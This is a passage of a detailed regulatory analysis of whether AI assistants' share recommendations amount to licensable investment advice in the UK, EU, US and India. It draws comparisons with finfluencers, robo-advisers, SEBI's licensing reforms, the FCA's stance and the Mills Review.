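Under the FCA's guidance, a recommendation can count as personal even if the firm ignored what it knew about the customer, because the test is what the customer could reasonably expect. A customer who told a firm their objectives and returns through the same channel for a similar service may reasonably assume that the firm is still using them. ChatGPT can remember users' goals between conversations, so its users have good grounds for the same assumption. *One Size Fits None* found that AI models largely ignore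 most of a client's circumstances when they recommend a portfolio. That is a reason to doubt the advice, but it would not make the advice less personal under the guidance.

If a website lets customers choose a level of risk and then lists every product it sells at that level, the FCA doesn't normally regard the list as a personal recommendation. That can change if the site combines the customer's inputs in a more complicated way. A suggested portfolio with a percentage for each investment, for example, is likely to be a personal recommendation. Much of what people ask AI assistants for would likely fall into the same category.

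The exception for communications to the public doesn't cover the assistant either. The FCA's *PERG 7.3 Does the activity require authorisation?* lists an "internet communication", alongside newspapers and broadcasts, among the things that should not normally amount to a personal recommendation. But under the FCA's guidance on personal recommendations, being online isn't enough. The exception does not apply to a website, even one open to everyone, if it tailors its output to one person and shows it only to them, much as an AI assistant does.

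### The United Kingdom

The UK has two tests for regulated investment advice, and an unauthorised business faces the wider one. Article 53 of the Regulated Activities Order covers advice given to a person as an investor or potential investor on the merits of buying, selling, holding or otherwise dealing in a particular investment, even if the advice isn't personal. The narrower EU-style test, which excludes recommendations issued exclusively to the public, applies only to firms that the FCA has already authorised to do something else.

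The Tarn Foods video therefore has much less protection in the UK than in the EU. An authorised broker who published it could rely on the public exception, but an unauthorised finfluencer cannot. The two tests also give different results in one of the FCA's worked examples, where a customer reads a list of investments sorted into risk categories, along with an explanation of the categories, and decides which one fits. The FCA does not regard this as a personal recommendation, but says it is "likely to be regulated advice" if the firm behind the list is not appropriately authorised, because sorting investments by risk involves value judgments about them.

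Finfluencers can try to rely on a media exclusion. Article 54, *Advice given in newspapers etc*, excludes written advice in a newspaper, magazine or other periodical, or in a service of regularly updated news or information. The FCA's *PERG 7.4 Does the article 54 exclusion apply?* adds television and radio programmes to the list of formats. The principal purpose of the publication or service must not be to give investment advice, or to lead people to buy or sell. A lifestyle channel that mentions Tarn Foods once might pass the purpose test, though someone would still have to decide whether a YouTube video is a "television programme". A channel called something like Daily Stock Picks would fail the purpose test. The UK's rules on financial promotions can also apply to a video, even if it isn't advice.

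The first question about an AI assistant's reply is whether it is advice or only information. The FCA's *PERG 8.28 Advice or information* treats information as facts and figures, and advice as something with an element of opinion. A firm may compare the risks and benefits of two investments, or explain an investment's terms, without advising. It gives advice when it comments on what the facts mean for the customer's decision, or selects facts in a way that tends to influence that decision. Telling a customer "This investment is a very good buy" is still advice even if the adviser adds that the choice is the customer's because the adviser doesn't know their finances.

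The FCA also looks at the question that prompted the reply. Almost anything said in reply to a request for a recommendation will probably count as advice, whereas a factual answer to a factual question may be no more than information. So an assistant asked what Tarn Foods earned last year can give the figure, but one asked "should I buy it?" may be advising even if it lists pros and cons without giving a verdict. The overall test is whether an impartial observer would conclude that the customer could reasonably have understood the words as advice.

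Words produced by software can count as advice just as a person's can. According to the FCA's *PERG 8.30 Medium used to give advice or information*, which dates from well before AI assistants, buy, sell or hold signals that software generates for particular investments are generally advice. The adviser is the person responsible for providing the software, who can therefore be liable for what it recommends.

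A person needs authorisation only if they also carry on the activity "by way of business". For investment advice, the Treasury has made that test stricter, and the person must be carrying on the business of advising. The FCA explains that this must be a business in its own right. The FCA's *PERG 8.34 The business test* says that this usually means some regularity and some expectation of direct or indirect financial benefit. A pub landlord who tips shares to the regulars is not in the business of advising, whether or not the tips are good.

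### What might still shelter the assistant

Judged on its words alone, the assistant's reply about Tarn Foods is investment advice in all four jurisdictions. The video fares better almost everywhere.

| Jurisdiction | Video to everyone | Reply to the 34-year-old | The provider's best remaining argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Excluded if impersonal, disinterested and regular | Advice | It is not in the business of advising, or nobody pays it to |
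| India | Outside the adviser rules, but possibly inside the research analyst rules | Advice | It receives no consideration for advice |
| European Union | Not investment advice | Advice | Advice is a side effect of another business, and nobody pays for it specifically |
| United Kingdom | Advice, unless the media exclusion or the business test helps | Advice | Advising is not a business in its own right for the provider |

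Providers don't present their assistants as financial advisers, and OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT is no replacement for one, but this offers limited protection. In India and under the SEC staff's reading, a business can become an adviser by holding itself out as one, but it can also qualify by regularly giving advice for consideration. In the UK, the impartial observer would consider what the provider has told the user as part of the context, along with the user's direct question and the assistant's direct answer.

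The argument that an AI assistant is free to use is stronger in some jurisdictions than in others. The SEC staff count compensation from any source, and India's definition includes any economic benefit, although the benefit must still be for the advice. A provider can argue that users pay for a general tool and advertisers pay for attention. The FCA, however, points out that a website that is free to its users can be a business funded by advertising or sponsorship. The argument is strongest in the EU, where MiFID II exempts people who give investment advice in the course of another professional activity, provided that nobody specifically pays for the advice. Lawmakers presumably had professionals such as accountants in mind, and whether a general-purpose AI service counts as a similar "professional activity" is an open question. The argument would also be weaker if a provider charged extra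 for a finance feature.

The fact that the user asked is, on its own, the weakest argument that an answer isn't advice. The EU definition expressly includes advice that a client requests, and in the UK an answer is more likely to be advice if the user asked for a recommendation. The user's request does matter in two narrower ways.

The line depends partly on how much control the user has. The FCA makes an exception for software whose user must set so many of the parameters and enter so much of the information that the buy or sell signals are really the user's own. Someone who chooses ten financial ratios, sets a cut-off for each, and has an AI assistant run the screen might qualify. The 34-year-old had much less control, having typed only a couple of facts and a question.

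The other concerns providers abroad. MiFID II lets a firm outside the EU serve a client who approached it entirely on their own initiative, and the UK has a comparable exclusion for overseas advisers who respond to a legitimate approach. Neither covers a provider that gives the advice from an establishment inside the territory, and OpenAI contracts with EU users through an Irish company.

Most of these defences concern the provider's business much more than the conversation. That is an awkward place to draw the line, because the user's risk depends on what the assistant said about Tarn Foods, not on whether the provider is in the business of advising.

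### The FCA's position and Fatchett's objection

In its perimeter report of March 2026, the FCA states that people who use general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude for financial decisions "aren't receiving regulated advice". But it says that a language model that a firm deploys specifically to give financial advice "likely falls within the perimeter". The FCA doesn't list general-purpose assistants among the areas where it wants Parliament to change the perimeter. Its stated focus is making sure that consumers understand what is regulated.

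The report doesn't work through Article 53. Its stated reason is that general-purpose tools "aren't set up to help consumers with financial advice, research, or decision making". But Article 53 applies to whatever advice a person actually gives, regardless of the tool's purpose. Purpose does matter to the media exclusion, which an assistant can't easily use, and probably to the business test. The business test is the most likely legal basis for the FCA's conclusion, if there is one.

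David Geale, the FCA's executive director for consumers, payments and competition, came close to confirming this before a House of Lords committee on 2 September 2026. According to Insurance Post's *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT*, he told peers that the FCA cannot impose requirements on AI firms "that aren't necessarily doing it by way of regulated business". He conceded that things get "blurry" when people use an assistant for some form of recommendation. When one peer said that an AI tool had told them whether an insurance policy suited their needs, Geale replied that Parliament sets the perimeter, not the FCA. He is right, but that leaves open how to interpret the perimeter Parliament has already set.

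Geale gave another reason when a peer compared ChatGPT with price comparison websites, which the FCA does regulate. The websites earn money from the transactions that customers make through them, whereas consumers cannot currently make a transaction through the AI. This is a sensible way to separate the two businesses, but it has little to do with advice. A human adviser who tells a client to buy Tarn Foods has given advice even if the client has to place the order.

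In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, Gareth Fatchett challenges the FCA's conclusion that consumers who use general-purpose AI for investment decisions are not receiving regulated advice. Fatchett points out that the FCA accepts both that consumers increasingly use AI this way and that the answers may be misleading or out of date, and thinks the conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny". To test it, Fatchett and colleagues asked a selection of widely available AI models for discrete pieces of financial advice. This approach makes sense because Article 53 is about what someone says to an investor, and anyone can find out what an assistant says by asking it. Such a test can show that assistants give advice but not that providers are in the business of giving it, and the article acknowledges "genuine legal complications".

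The FCA's guidance supports Fatchett on the content of the advice. It covers software that produces buy signals, makes the software's provider responsible, and treats almost any answer to a request for a recommendation as advice. The FCA has already applied that guidance to AI. In January 2025 it replied to a company that had asked whether its AI product for financial advisers needed authorisation. The product took notes, updated client records and drafted documents, including letters explaining why a recommendation suited a client. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum published the reply as *FCA Authorisation and Data Protection Considerations for Firms using AI* (2025). The reply was informal and left the decision to the company, but the FCA suggested that the company might be arranging investment deals, told it to consider Article 53, and quoted the passage on software signals. It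 is odd that a drafting tool for licensed advisers got that warning when an assistant that tells the public what to buy is outside the perimeter.

The FCA's best answer is the business test. Answering questions about shares is a small part of what a general-purpose assistant does, so its provider isn't obviously carrying on an advice business in its own right. Mills reports having seen no technology firm trying to enter financial services as a core line of business.

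This argument is getting weaker, though. ChatGPT answers money questions every day, which is regular by any standard, and OpenAI earns money from many of the people who ask, through subscriptions or advertising. Two months after the FCA's report described general-purpose tools as not set up for financial decisions, OpenAI opened its finance feature, which reads users' accounts, in the US. If OpenAI brought it to the UK, the FCA would have to decide whether ChatGPT with the feature is still general-purpose or a model deployed for financial advice.

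The FCA may also have practical reasons for caution. Giving regulated advice without authorisation is a criminal offence in the UK, so a finding that Article 53 covers ordinary assistants would put every large provider in breach at once. Providers might then block money questions altogether, which would hurt the many people who have no other help. That risk is a reason to change the law carefully or write a suitable exemption, but a poor reason to interpret "advice" differently when a popular product gives it.

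Fatchett seems to be right that the FCA has not justified its position, but that doesn't show the position is wrong. Only a court could settle that question, and the FCA's guidance wouldn't bind the court.

### From informing to recommending to acting

Mills examines what happens to the boundary as AI systems do more. The review sorts uses of AI into five levels according to the role left to the human. The 34-year-old could go through all five with Tarn Foods.

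A user acting as an *operator* treats the assistant as a tool and asks it what a dividend is. A *collaborator* works with it to compare Tarn Foods with two rivals. When the user is a *consultant*, a slightly confusing name, the assistant recommends a share and the user decides. An *approver* signs off on an order that the assistant has prepared. An *observer* sets limits and watches while the assistant buys and sells within them.

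Mills thinks the perimeter works well only at the first of these levels. When a person and an AI compare options together, the assistant already influences the outcome by choosing which options to include and how to rank and present them, and this can happen without a licensed firm. Mills finds that the distinction between regulated advice and guidance holds up for longer, but runs into difficulty once the assistant makes personalised recommendations. Mills warns that by the fifth level, an assistant might manage someone's money continuously without anyone giving regulated advice in the usual sense.

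The review describes the middle of this range as a problem of "functional equivalence", in which an unlicensed tool does much the same thing as a licensed adviser but may remain outside the regulatory perimeter. That framing largely accepts the FCA's position. Mills describes regulated advice as a personal recommendation based on individual circumstances, but that is the test for firms that are already authorised. An unauthorised provider faces the wider test in Article 53, so its assistant could be giving advice even at the collaborator level if its comparison of Tarn Foods with its rivals amounted to a judgment on which to buy. The gap that Mills describes may therefore come partly from how the FCA applies the law rather than from the law itself. Mills does want the FCA's lawyers to examine how the business test applies to general-purpose tools.

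The last two levels may be easier for the law than Mills suggests, because an assistant that places an order does more than advise. Arranging deals in investments is a separate regulated activity in the UK, and the FCA told the drafting-tool company that this activity covers involvement without which a particular transaction would not take place. Managing someone's investments at one's own discretion also needs authorisation. A provider whose assistant bought Tarn Foods for the 34-year-old would have trouble claiming that it had only supplied information. Responsibility could still be hard to assign if the assistant, the trading app and the brokerage account came from three different companies. The business test would also still apply. But the present rules are probably hardest to apply at the stage AI assistants have already reached, where the assistant recommends and the user acts.

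Licensed firms told Mills that the rules stop them from offering the kind of personalised help that AI platforms give freely. The FCA has tried to loosen the rules with "targeted support", which since April 2026 has let firms make suggestions to groups of consumers with common characteristics, for example about their pensions. A bank using it can tell people in a similar position to the 34-year-old what might suit that group, while ChatGPT can tell the 34-year-old what would suit them in particular and, in the FCA's view, needs no licence to do so. The wording of Article 53 is less strict for the bank, since it covers an authorised firm only if its recommendation is personal, but the bank has a regulator that checks on it and the AI provider doesn't.

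The providers' business plans may move the boundary. If a provider adopted the referral arrangements that Mills expects and took a commission whenever a user opened an account with a broker, it would earn money from transactions, the feature Geale used to distinguish price comparison websites from ChatGPT. It would also find it much harder to argue, in any of the four jurisdictions, that nobody pays it for recommendations.

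## Registration: what a licence demands and who could hold one

If an AI assistant's reply about Tarn Foods is investment advice, the business behind it usually needs a licence. Regulators applied the same rule to finfluencers, and India has gone furthest in applying it. SEBI has made its licences easier to get, set limits on what counts as teaching, and frozen most of one trainer's income for allegedly exceeding them.

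### What SEBI asks for

SEBI has two licences, one for research analysts and one for investment advisers. The research analyst licence fits a finfluencer, and its holder does not have to check whether a share suits a particular reader. An AI assistant that considers a user's age and savings does an investment adviser's job, and SEBI requires much more of advisers.

An adviser needs a degree and must pass exams run by the National Institute of Securities Markets, a training body that SEBI set up. Before recommending anything, the adviser must draw up a risk profile covering the client's age, income, existing investments, debts, goals and willingness to accept losses. The adviser needs a reasonable basis for believing that each recommendation fits the profile. The adviser must keep the profile, the advice, the signed reasons for it and a record of client conversations for five years. An accountant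 or company secretary audits the business every year.

SEBI also restricts how advisers earn money. Registered advisers can't collect commission from a fund or broker on products they recommend to clients. A flat fee can't exceed Rs 151,000 (roughly $1,700) a year per family.

In December 2024 SEBI made it easier to become an adviser.

| Requirement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Postgraduate qualification in a relevant subject | Degree in a relevant subject |
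| Experience | Five years | None |
| Financial backing | Net worth of Rs 500,000 for an individual or Rs 5 million for a company | Deposit of Rs 100,000 to Rs 1 million, rising with the number of clients |
| Part-time practice | No | Yes, with up to 75 clients |
| Point at which an individual must form a company | 150 clients | 300 clients or Rs 30 million in yearly fees |

Unlike the old net worth test, the deposit is money held in a bank that can be used to pay a client if an adviser loses a dispute and doesn't pay.

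The same reform covered AI, but only its use by licensed people. An adviser who uses AI tools is solely responsible for advice based on their output, and must tell clients how far the business relies on these tools. An Indian adviser who pastes a ChatGPT answer into a client's report is therefore fully responsible for it, but the rule does not apply when a client asks ChatGPT directly.

SEBI changed the conditions for registration but left the daily duties largely unchanged, which seems to explain much of what happened next.

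### Teaching without a licence

Anyone in India may teach people about investing without a licence. CFA Institute explains that SEBI looks at what a person does, not what they call it, so the rules begin to apply when the content turns into recommendations, advice or claims about returns.

But a lesson can contain a tip. A trainer who shows the class this morning's Tarn Foods chart and explains why its pattern usually comes before a jump in price has taught something about charts, and has also told the class to buy Tarn Foods.

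In January 2025 SEBI barred people who claim to be only educating from using the last three months' prices to discuss a security in a way that points to its future price or amounts to a recommendation. The ban applies even if they use a code name for the security. A year later SEBI proposed shortening the lag to 30 days. A lag of any length makes the rule easier to enforce, because an inspector can mostly check the date on the chart instead of working out what the trainer meant.

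The same test would not work for an AI assistant. A course on reading company accounts can use last year's figures, but someone who asks an assistant about Tarn Foods wants current information. An assistant with web search would break a 30-day lag almost every time it discussed a named share. The provider could comply by limiting the assistant to general explanations, which would make it safer but leave it unable to give users the current information they want.

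The biggest test of the boundary so far is the case of Avadhut Sathe, who runs a trading academy in the state of Maharashtra. In an interim order of December 2025, SEBI alleged that the academy had used its courses to tell participants which shares to buy and sell, partly while the market was open, and that neither Sathe nor the academy was licensed to do so. According to the order, they had collected about Rs 6.01 billion from more than 337,000 people. SEBI impounded Rs 5.46 billion of that, about $60 million, and barred both from the securities market.

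SEBI issued the order without hearing Sathe first, so its findings are allegations. Sathe and the academy went to the Securities Appellate Tribunal, which let the academy draw on some of the frozen money for running costs while the dispute continued.

Even so, the order was for more than 5,000 times the largest deposit that SEBI asks of a registered adviser, so on cost alone, registering would have been an easy choice. SEBI treated about nine-tenths of the course income as the proceeds of unlicensed advice, so calling the courses "education" protected very little of it.

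### Why so few finfluencers register

In 2024 CFA Institute reviewed the posts of 51 prominent Indian finfluencers and found that only one was registered with SEBI. Its 2026 report examined what 48 of them posted between January and October 2025, as the other three had left social media. Three of the 48 (6%) were registered. Sixteen (33%, the same proportion as in the earlier review) told followers to buy, sell or hold a particular listed share, and only two of those sixteen held a licence.

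Two people account for the rise from 2% to 6%, so it may mean nothing. More than half the sample have over a million followers and only three people have fewer than 100,000, so the figures are also weak evidence about small accounts. The whole study period fell after SEBI had lowered its entry requirements, but before the Sathe order and before a May 2026 rule that made registered people show their registration number on every post. The study is therefore close to a test of easier entry on its own, which led hardly anyone in the sample to register.

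Lack of qualifications is probably not why so few registered. Two-thirds of the sample said they had a relevant degree or professional certificate, most often in chartered accountancy. About 8%, or four people, held the research analyst certificate, one more than the number registered. The deposit can't be much of an obstacle to someone with a million followers either.

The duties that come after registration look like a better explanation. A finfluencer who becomes an adviser gives up referral commission on clients. SEBI's advertising code also stops advisers and analysts from using testimonials, boasting about past performance or promising returns, which rules out much of what makes a finfluencer's channel grow. Registration also brings record-keeping and a yearly audit. Staying unregistered carried little risk, since SEBI had penalised only two of the 48.

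CFA Institute's *India's Finfluencer Challenge* (2026) draws a different lesson. It argues that the core problem is making clear when a post becomes regulated advice, not simply bringing more people into the system. That may be right for the grey area between education and tips, but it doesn't fit the fourteen unlicensed people in its own study who gave explicit recommendations. The study counted only direct instructions about a named company, and someone who says "buy Tarn Foods" has not misunderstood where education ends. There is some doubt about which SEBI licence such a person needs, since open broadcasts are exempt from the adviser rules but not from the analyst rules, but that is unlikely to explain why all fourteen are unlicensed.

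AI providers are few and easy to find, so they would struggle to operate unlicensed without being noticed. But like a finfluencer, a provider would weigh what it would give up by holding a licence against what it would lose by avoiding the activity that requires one.

### Robo-advisers

Financial regulators have already licensed businesses whose advice comes from software. A robo-adviser is an online service that asks customers about a dozen questions, places them in one of a few ready-made portfolios, usually of index funds, and rebalances the portfolio automatically. In the United States, the company registers with the SEC as an investment adviser. Like a human adviser, it has a fiduciary duty to act in its clients' best interest. The algorithm itself is not licensed, and the SEC does not approve it in advance.

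In 2017, SEC staff explained how an investment adviser's ordinary duties apply to a robo-adviser. The company should ask customers enough questions to support its advice, and consider how to handle contradictory answers, for instance by having the software point them out. It should test its code before use and periodically afterwards, check that changes will not harm clients' accounts, and supervise any outside developer who wrote the code.

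The licence also gave the SEC duties to enforce. Wealthfront, one of the first robo-advisers, told clients that it monitored their accounts for a type of trade that can cancel a tax benefit. It didn't, and such trades occurred in at least 31% of the accounts using the tax strategy. Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty in 2018. In 2022 three subsidiaries of the broker Charles Schwab agreed to pay $187 million, meant for affected clients, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. They had advertised a robo-adviser with no hidden fees, but its portfolios held large amounts of cash that earned money for Schwab and left many clients worse off. A finfluencer's followers have no comparable claim on a registered company for a bad video.

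American rules contain a description that fits AI assistants. The SEC lets advisers that operate only online register with it nationally instead of state by state, and since 2024 it has defined their service as advice that software generates from personal information each client supplies. The SEC had robo-advisers in mind, but the definition also fairly describes the reply to the 34-year-old.

Robo-advisers are a weaker precedent for checking the advice. A robo-adviser has a fixed list of questions and a short list of portfolios, and the same answers always lead to the same result, so its staff can check every possible outcome. An AI assistant takes any question in any wording and may answer the same question differently each time. Nobody can check all of its possible answers, so a regulator would have to sample them and decide how many bad ones are too many. Regulators have never had to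 state such a limit openly when licensing human advisers.

### Applying the requirements to an AI assistant

SEBI requires an Indian advisory company to have a qualified principal officer, and the staff who advise its clients must be certified. An AI provider could hire a qualified officer, but no member of its staff writes the answers. The model could take the exam itself and would very likely pass, but a pass would prove less than it does for a person. Examiners assume that someone who answers the exam questions correctly can also handle questions that weren't on the exam. That assumption is less safe for a model, since the models in Saturn's test did much worse on complex questions than on simple ones. A better exam for a model would be a large set of realistic cases that the provider hasn't seen and an outsider marks.

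The exam requirement also means there is a person to blame. The UK's Senior Managers Regime achieves this differently, by having a financial firm assign each area of its business to a named executive, who must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches there. Mills finds that this works well as long as the AI recommends and a human decides, but becomes harder to apply once the AI acts continuously and no one can show meaningful human control. In most conversations about money, AI assistants still only recommend and a human decides, so this requirement looks easier to meet than the exam.

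*How to check suitability.* A licensed adviser has to ask about the client's circumstances, while an assistant mostly works with what the user mentions. A provider could make its assistant ask the standard questions whenever it is about to recommend an investment, but not when a user only wants to know what a bond is. The assistant might still fail the suitability rule if it ignored most of the answers, as the models in *One Size Fits None* did.

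An auditor can test whether an assistant suits its advice to the client in a way that isn't possible with a human adviser. The auditor can invent two clients who differ only in age, put both through the assistant a few hundred times, and see whether the 64-year-old gets a safer portfolio than the 30-year-old. Greg Davies of Oxford Risk, a behavioural finance company, calls for "auditable suitability logic" in International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*. Tests with invented clients come closest to this, because an assistant's own account of its reasons may not describe what produced the answer. The signed reasons SEBI requires are useful because a person has put their name to them. Providers already store conversations, so they can easily meet the rest of the record-keeping rule, although five years is a long time to keep people's worries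 about debt on file.

A conventional licence fits AI assistants worst when the underlying model changes. A human adviser usually changes little in the six months after qualifying. Mills began work in late 2025 and by July 2026 had counted more than 20 new frontier models and hundreds of smaller variants. A licence based on one model's test results would soon cover advice from another.

Approving every new version in advance would be slow, and providers would probably keep using old models for financial questions. The robo-adviser approach seems more practical. The company tests each change before and after release and keeps the results, and the regulator inspects the testing. Mills also doubts that a single check at the start is enough for general-purpose models, whose behaviour can drift. Anyone could run the public audit from *Same Person, Different Advice* on each new version. A regulator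 might then require notice only when the recommended portfolios shift by more than a set amount.

The FCA has begun to address changes to products, but not changes to the model behind an assistant. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that a company may have to reassess whether it needs authorisation when it extends an existing product, for instance by adding functions to an app that only presented information. A new model can change what an assistant tells a million people about their pensions without adding any functions.

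Access to redress may be the most valuable part of a licence for users. In the UK, customers of an authorised adviser can generally turn to the ombudsman and the compensation scheme. Two in five people who use AI for personal finance already believe they have some such protection, and a licence would give it to many of them. Mills notes that consumer law may already provide redress in some cases, but that the Law Commission found its effectiveness depends on context.

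The deposit required for a licence would have to be larger, however. SEBI's is capped at Rs 1 million, for advisers with more than 1,000 clients. Spread over the 200 million people a month who take money questions to ChatGPT, that would be half a paisa each. Handling complaints individually would also be difficult, because if one in 10,000 of those users complained, there would be 20,000 cases a month. Since a flaw in a model affects everyone who asks a similar question, it would be better to treat it like a faulty product. The provider would find the conversations that contained the error, correct the advice and compensate people who acted on it. A provider that keeps conversation histories could do this far more easily than an advice firm searching through paper files.

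### Objections to a licence

The most serious objection to a licence is that it would take away free help from people who can't afford an adviser. Providers could avoid the licence without leaving the country by making their assistants refuse questions about investments or answer every one with a list of general considerations. Indian trainers call their tips education, but an AI provider could actually replace its advice with education, which would make the assistant much less useful.

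Supporters of licensing can reply that it need cover only recommendations about particular investments. Most of the other help people get from AI assistants, such as budgeting or explaining what a pension is, would not need a licence. Supporters can also point out that robo-advisers grew up under a full licence. Trade bodies add an argument about fairness. Maria Fritzsche of PIMFA, which represents UK wealth managers and advisers, told International Adviser that the perimeter should evolve while keeping a level playing field for regulated firms. PIMFA's members have an interest in this argument because they compete with free assistants, but the limits on targeted support give them a fair point.

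Providers might still respond to a licence requirement by having their assistants refuse financial questions. Robo-advisers sold only advice, so they needed a licence to stay in business. A general-purpose provider could drop share tips and lose very few subscribers. Its choice would depend on how much it hopes to earn from finance, and OpenAI's investment in account connections suggests that at least one provider would rather stay in that market. But if providers needed a full licence and faced a criminal penalty for getting it wrong, they would probably refuse at first.

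Davies responds that the advice gap "will not be closed by giving everyone a plausible-sounding chatbot". That is true if the chatbot is bad, but using a mediocre one may still be better than following a finfluencer or leaving money in a current account.

Open-weight models raise a different problem. Anyone can download one and run it on their own computer, where the developer never sees the conversation. Nobody is then operating a service that a regulator could license. This gap is fairly narrow, because most people use an assistant that a company hosts, and a company that offers an open-weight model to the public is an AI provider like any other. A person who runs a model at home is more like someone using a spreadsheet they built themselves. The remaining problem is anonymous apps that use an open-weight model to sell share tips from abroad, a business regulators already know from Telegram.

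The two objections are stronger together. A licence that misses some providers can still do a lot of good if the big ones take it up, but if they refuse, their users have a reason to look for an anonymous app.

People might also read too much into a licence. CFA Institute warns Indian investors about finfluencers who call themselves "SEBI compliant", which is not the same as being registered. Even an honest claim could mislead, because users who see that an assistant is authorised to advise on investments might trust it just as much on tax, which the licence would not cover.

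### Rules without a full licence

The Mills Review suggests a course between requiring a licence and doing nothing. Within three to six months of the July 2026 report, the FCA would examine how consumers use general-purpose models for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and how the existing rules apply to a conversation. It would then amend its guidance, recommend that the government change the regulatory perimeter, or leave things as they are. Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), a law firm's summary, stresses that Mills does not recommend extending the perimeter now.

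Mills also wants the FCA to monitor how much people rely on AI, talk to providers about their business models, and prepare tools to use in stages, each triggered by evidence of consumer harm, market distortion or firms exploiting the gap between regulated and unregulated business. That sounds sensible, but the harm from a poor AI answer happens in private, to one person at a time, and many of those affected will never find out that the answer was poor. A regulator that waits to observe harm could wait a long time unless providers give it data, and the FCA has no routine power to demand data from companies outside its perimeter.

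The main tool Mills has in mind is the Designated Activities Regime, which Parliament created in 2023. The Treasury names an activity, and the FCA can then write rules for anyone who carries it out, without requiring them to get full authorisation. Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services* describes the regime as a way to bring specific financial activities within the FCA's rules. The Treasury has already used the regime for short selling and public offers of shares.

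For AI assistants, the designated activity might be recommending particular investments through a general-purpose system. The FCA could then require providers to test their assistants on invented clients, report big changes after an update, and run a complaints process, while leaving them free to do everything else without permission. Providers would be fined for breaking a rule rather than prosecuted for advising at all, so they would have less reason to make their assistants refuse to advise. But users wouldn't automatically have access to the ombudsman or the compensation scheme, so the Treasury would have to add redress.

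Mills would go further in the longer run and give the FCA direct powers under this regime, as well as powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act. The UK's competition authority already uses that Act against unfair treatment of consumers in any sector.

### The FCA's answer

FCA chair Ashley Alder welcomed the review, saying in the FCA's announcement that the board was "enormously grateful" for a rich and comprehensive report. By October, FCA officials were more cautious. In a speech, Rusu asked AI providers for clearer disclaimers, and Sara Woodroffe, the head of consumer investments, told Professional Adviser that the FCA would not advocate legislative change on AI. The reason, quoted in the article's subheading, was "That is the appropriate proportionate response".

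Woodroffe spoke about three months after the review came out, when up to half of the time Mills had allowed for studying the question remained. Her statement appears to rule out one of the three outcomes that Skadden lists, a recommendation to change the perimeter before the evidence is in. It probably puts the Designated Activities Regime on hold as well, since only the Treasury can designate an activity, and Mills expects it to act on the FCA's recommendation. The FCA often says that Parliament sets the perimeter, but Parliament and the Treasury rely heavily on the FCA to tell them when the perimeter has stopped working.

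The FCA can still issue guidance, which Mills thinks could give companies the clarity they need without new legislation. It could explain, for example, when a general-purpose provider is in the business of advising. But guidance can't create a middle tier, so by declining to ask for legislation, the FCA has left itself with the two options that are hardest to defend. If it concludes that an assistant's recommendations are regulated advice, the provider needs full authorisation and has been committing an offence without it. Otherwise, the provider owes its users nothing under financial regulation.

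In November 2026, the FCA next turned to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Some of these products will need authorisation at launch, and others may come to need it later. Activities that may require it include payment services, credit broking, financial promotions and financial advice.

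The FCA tells companies that describing themselves as technology providers does not remove the need for authorisation, and that it will use its powers to step in if necessary (Stan, 2026, *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*). It also concedes that the personal context a language model works with can make the legal questions harder.

For agents, then, the FCA has come close to the robo-adviser model, in which the company that runs the software needs a licence for what the software does. OpenAI might have to register with the FCA for a different reason if it brought its finance feature to Britain, because a business that collects customers' account data from their banks there generally has to register whether or not it gives advice. The FCA has been much more lenient with assistants that only talk, expecting their providers to give clear and consistent disclaimers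 backed by operational safeguards. Financial advice is on the list of activities that may need authorisation, but a provider could fairly read the FCA's page as saying that an assistant which buys Tarn Foods for the 34-year-old needs a licence and one which tells the 34-year-old to buy it needs only a disclaimer, even if the user ends up with the same shares either way.

Registration can apply to AI assistants, but in changed form. The provider can hold the licence, as robo-adviser companies do, and named executives can answer for it. Repeated testing on invented clients would have to replace the exam and the one-off approval. Full authorisation would probably make general-purpose assistants refuse too many requests to be worth imposing now, so a lighter set of duties for giving advice, including redress, looks better. These duties would also be easier to introduce soon, while AI providers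 have barely started to earn commission. SEBI offered finfluencers a licence after they had built their incomes on commission, and most of them had too much to lose by accepting it.

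## Making authorised firms answer for those who speak for them

Few finfluencers are licensed, but many earn money from a licensed broker. A regulator can therefore hold the broker responsible for what the finfluencer says, without pursuing the finfluencer. The broker is easy to find and could lose its licence. It also knows whom it pays, because its referral links record who brought in each customer.

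The UK and the US allow these deals and make the firm responsible for the posts. India has banned most of them. The EU spent three years on a package that included finfluencer rules, but the European Parliament voted those rules down in November 2026.

### One sponsored post in the UK

Section 21 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 restricts financial promotions, which are invitations or inducements to engage in investment activity, communicated in the course of business. Only authorised firms may make them, unless a suitable authorised firm has approved the promotion or a Treasury order exempts it. Breaking this rule is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison and an unlimited fine. The FCA's *Finalised guidance on financial promotions on social media* (2024) explains how the rule applies to influencers.

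Suppose Pellworth, a fictional authorised broker, pays an unlicensed finfluencer for each follower who opens an account through the finfluencer's link. The finfluencer makes a TikTok video telling viewers to open a Pellworth account and buy shares in Tarn Foods.

The video encourages people to invest, and the finfluencer makes it in the course of business because each new account brings in money. The video also has to be capable of having an effect in the UK. A video made in Dubai meets that condition if people in the UK can watch it and open the account. The finfluencer isn't authorised and no exemption obviously fits, so an authorised firm has to approve the video before it goes up.

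Pellworth can approve the video itself, although the FCA tells firms to check whether they need its permission to approve other people's promotions. Someone competent and senior enough at Pellworth signs it off. The video must be fair, clear and not misleading, and give a balanced view of benefits and risks without relying on a link. If it promoted a high-risk investment such as a crypto token, a prescribed risk warning would have to stay on screen throughout, not just appear in the caption. Pellworth should keep its own copy, since TikTok may delete old posts.

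After the video goes up, Pellworth must monitor it for as long as people can see it, and must obtain a statement every three months that nothing material has changed.

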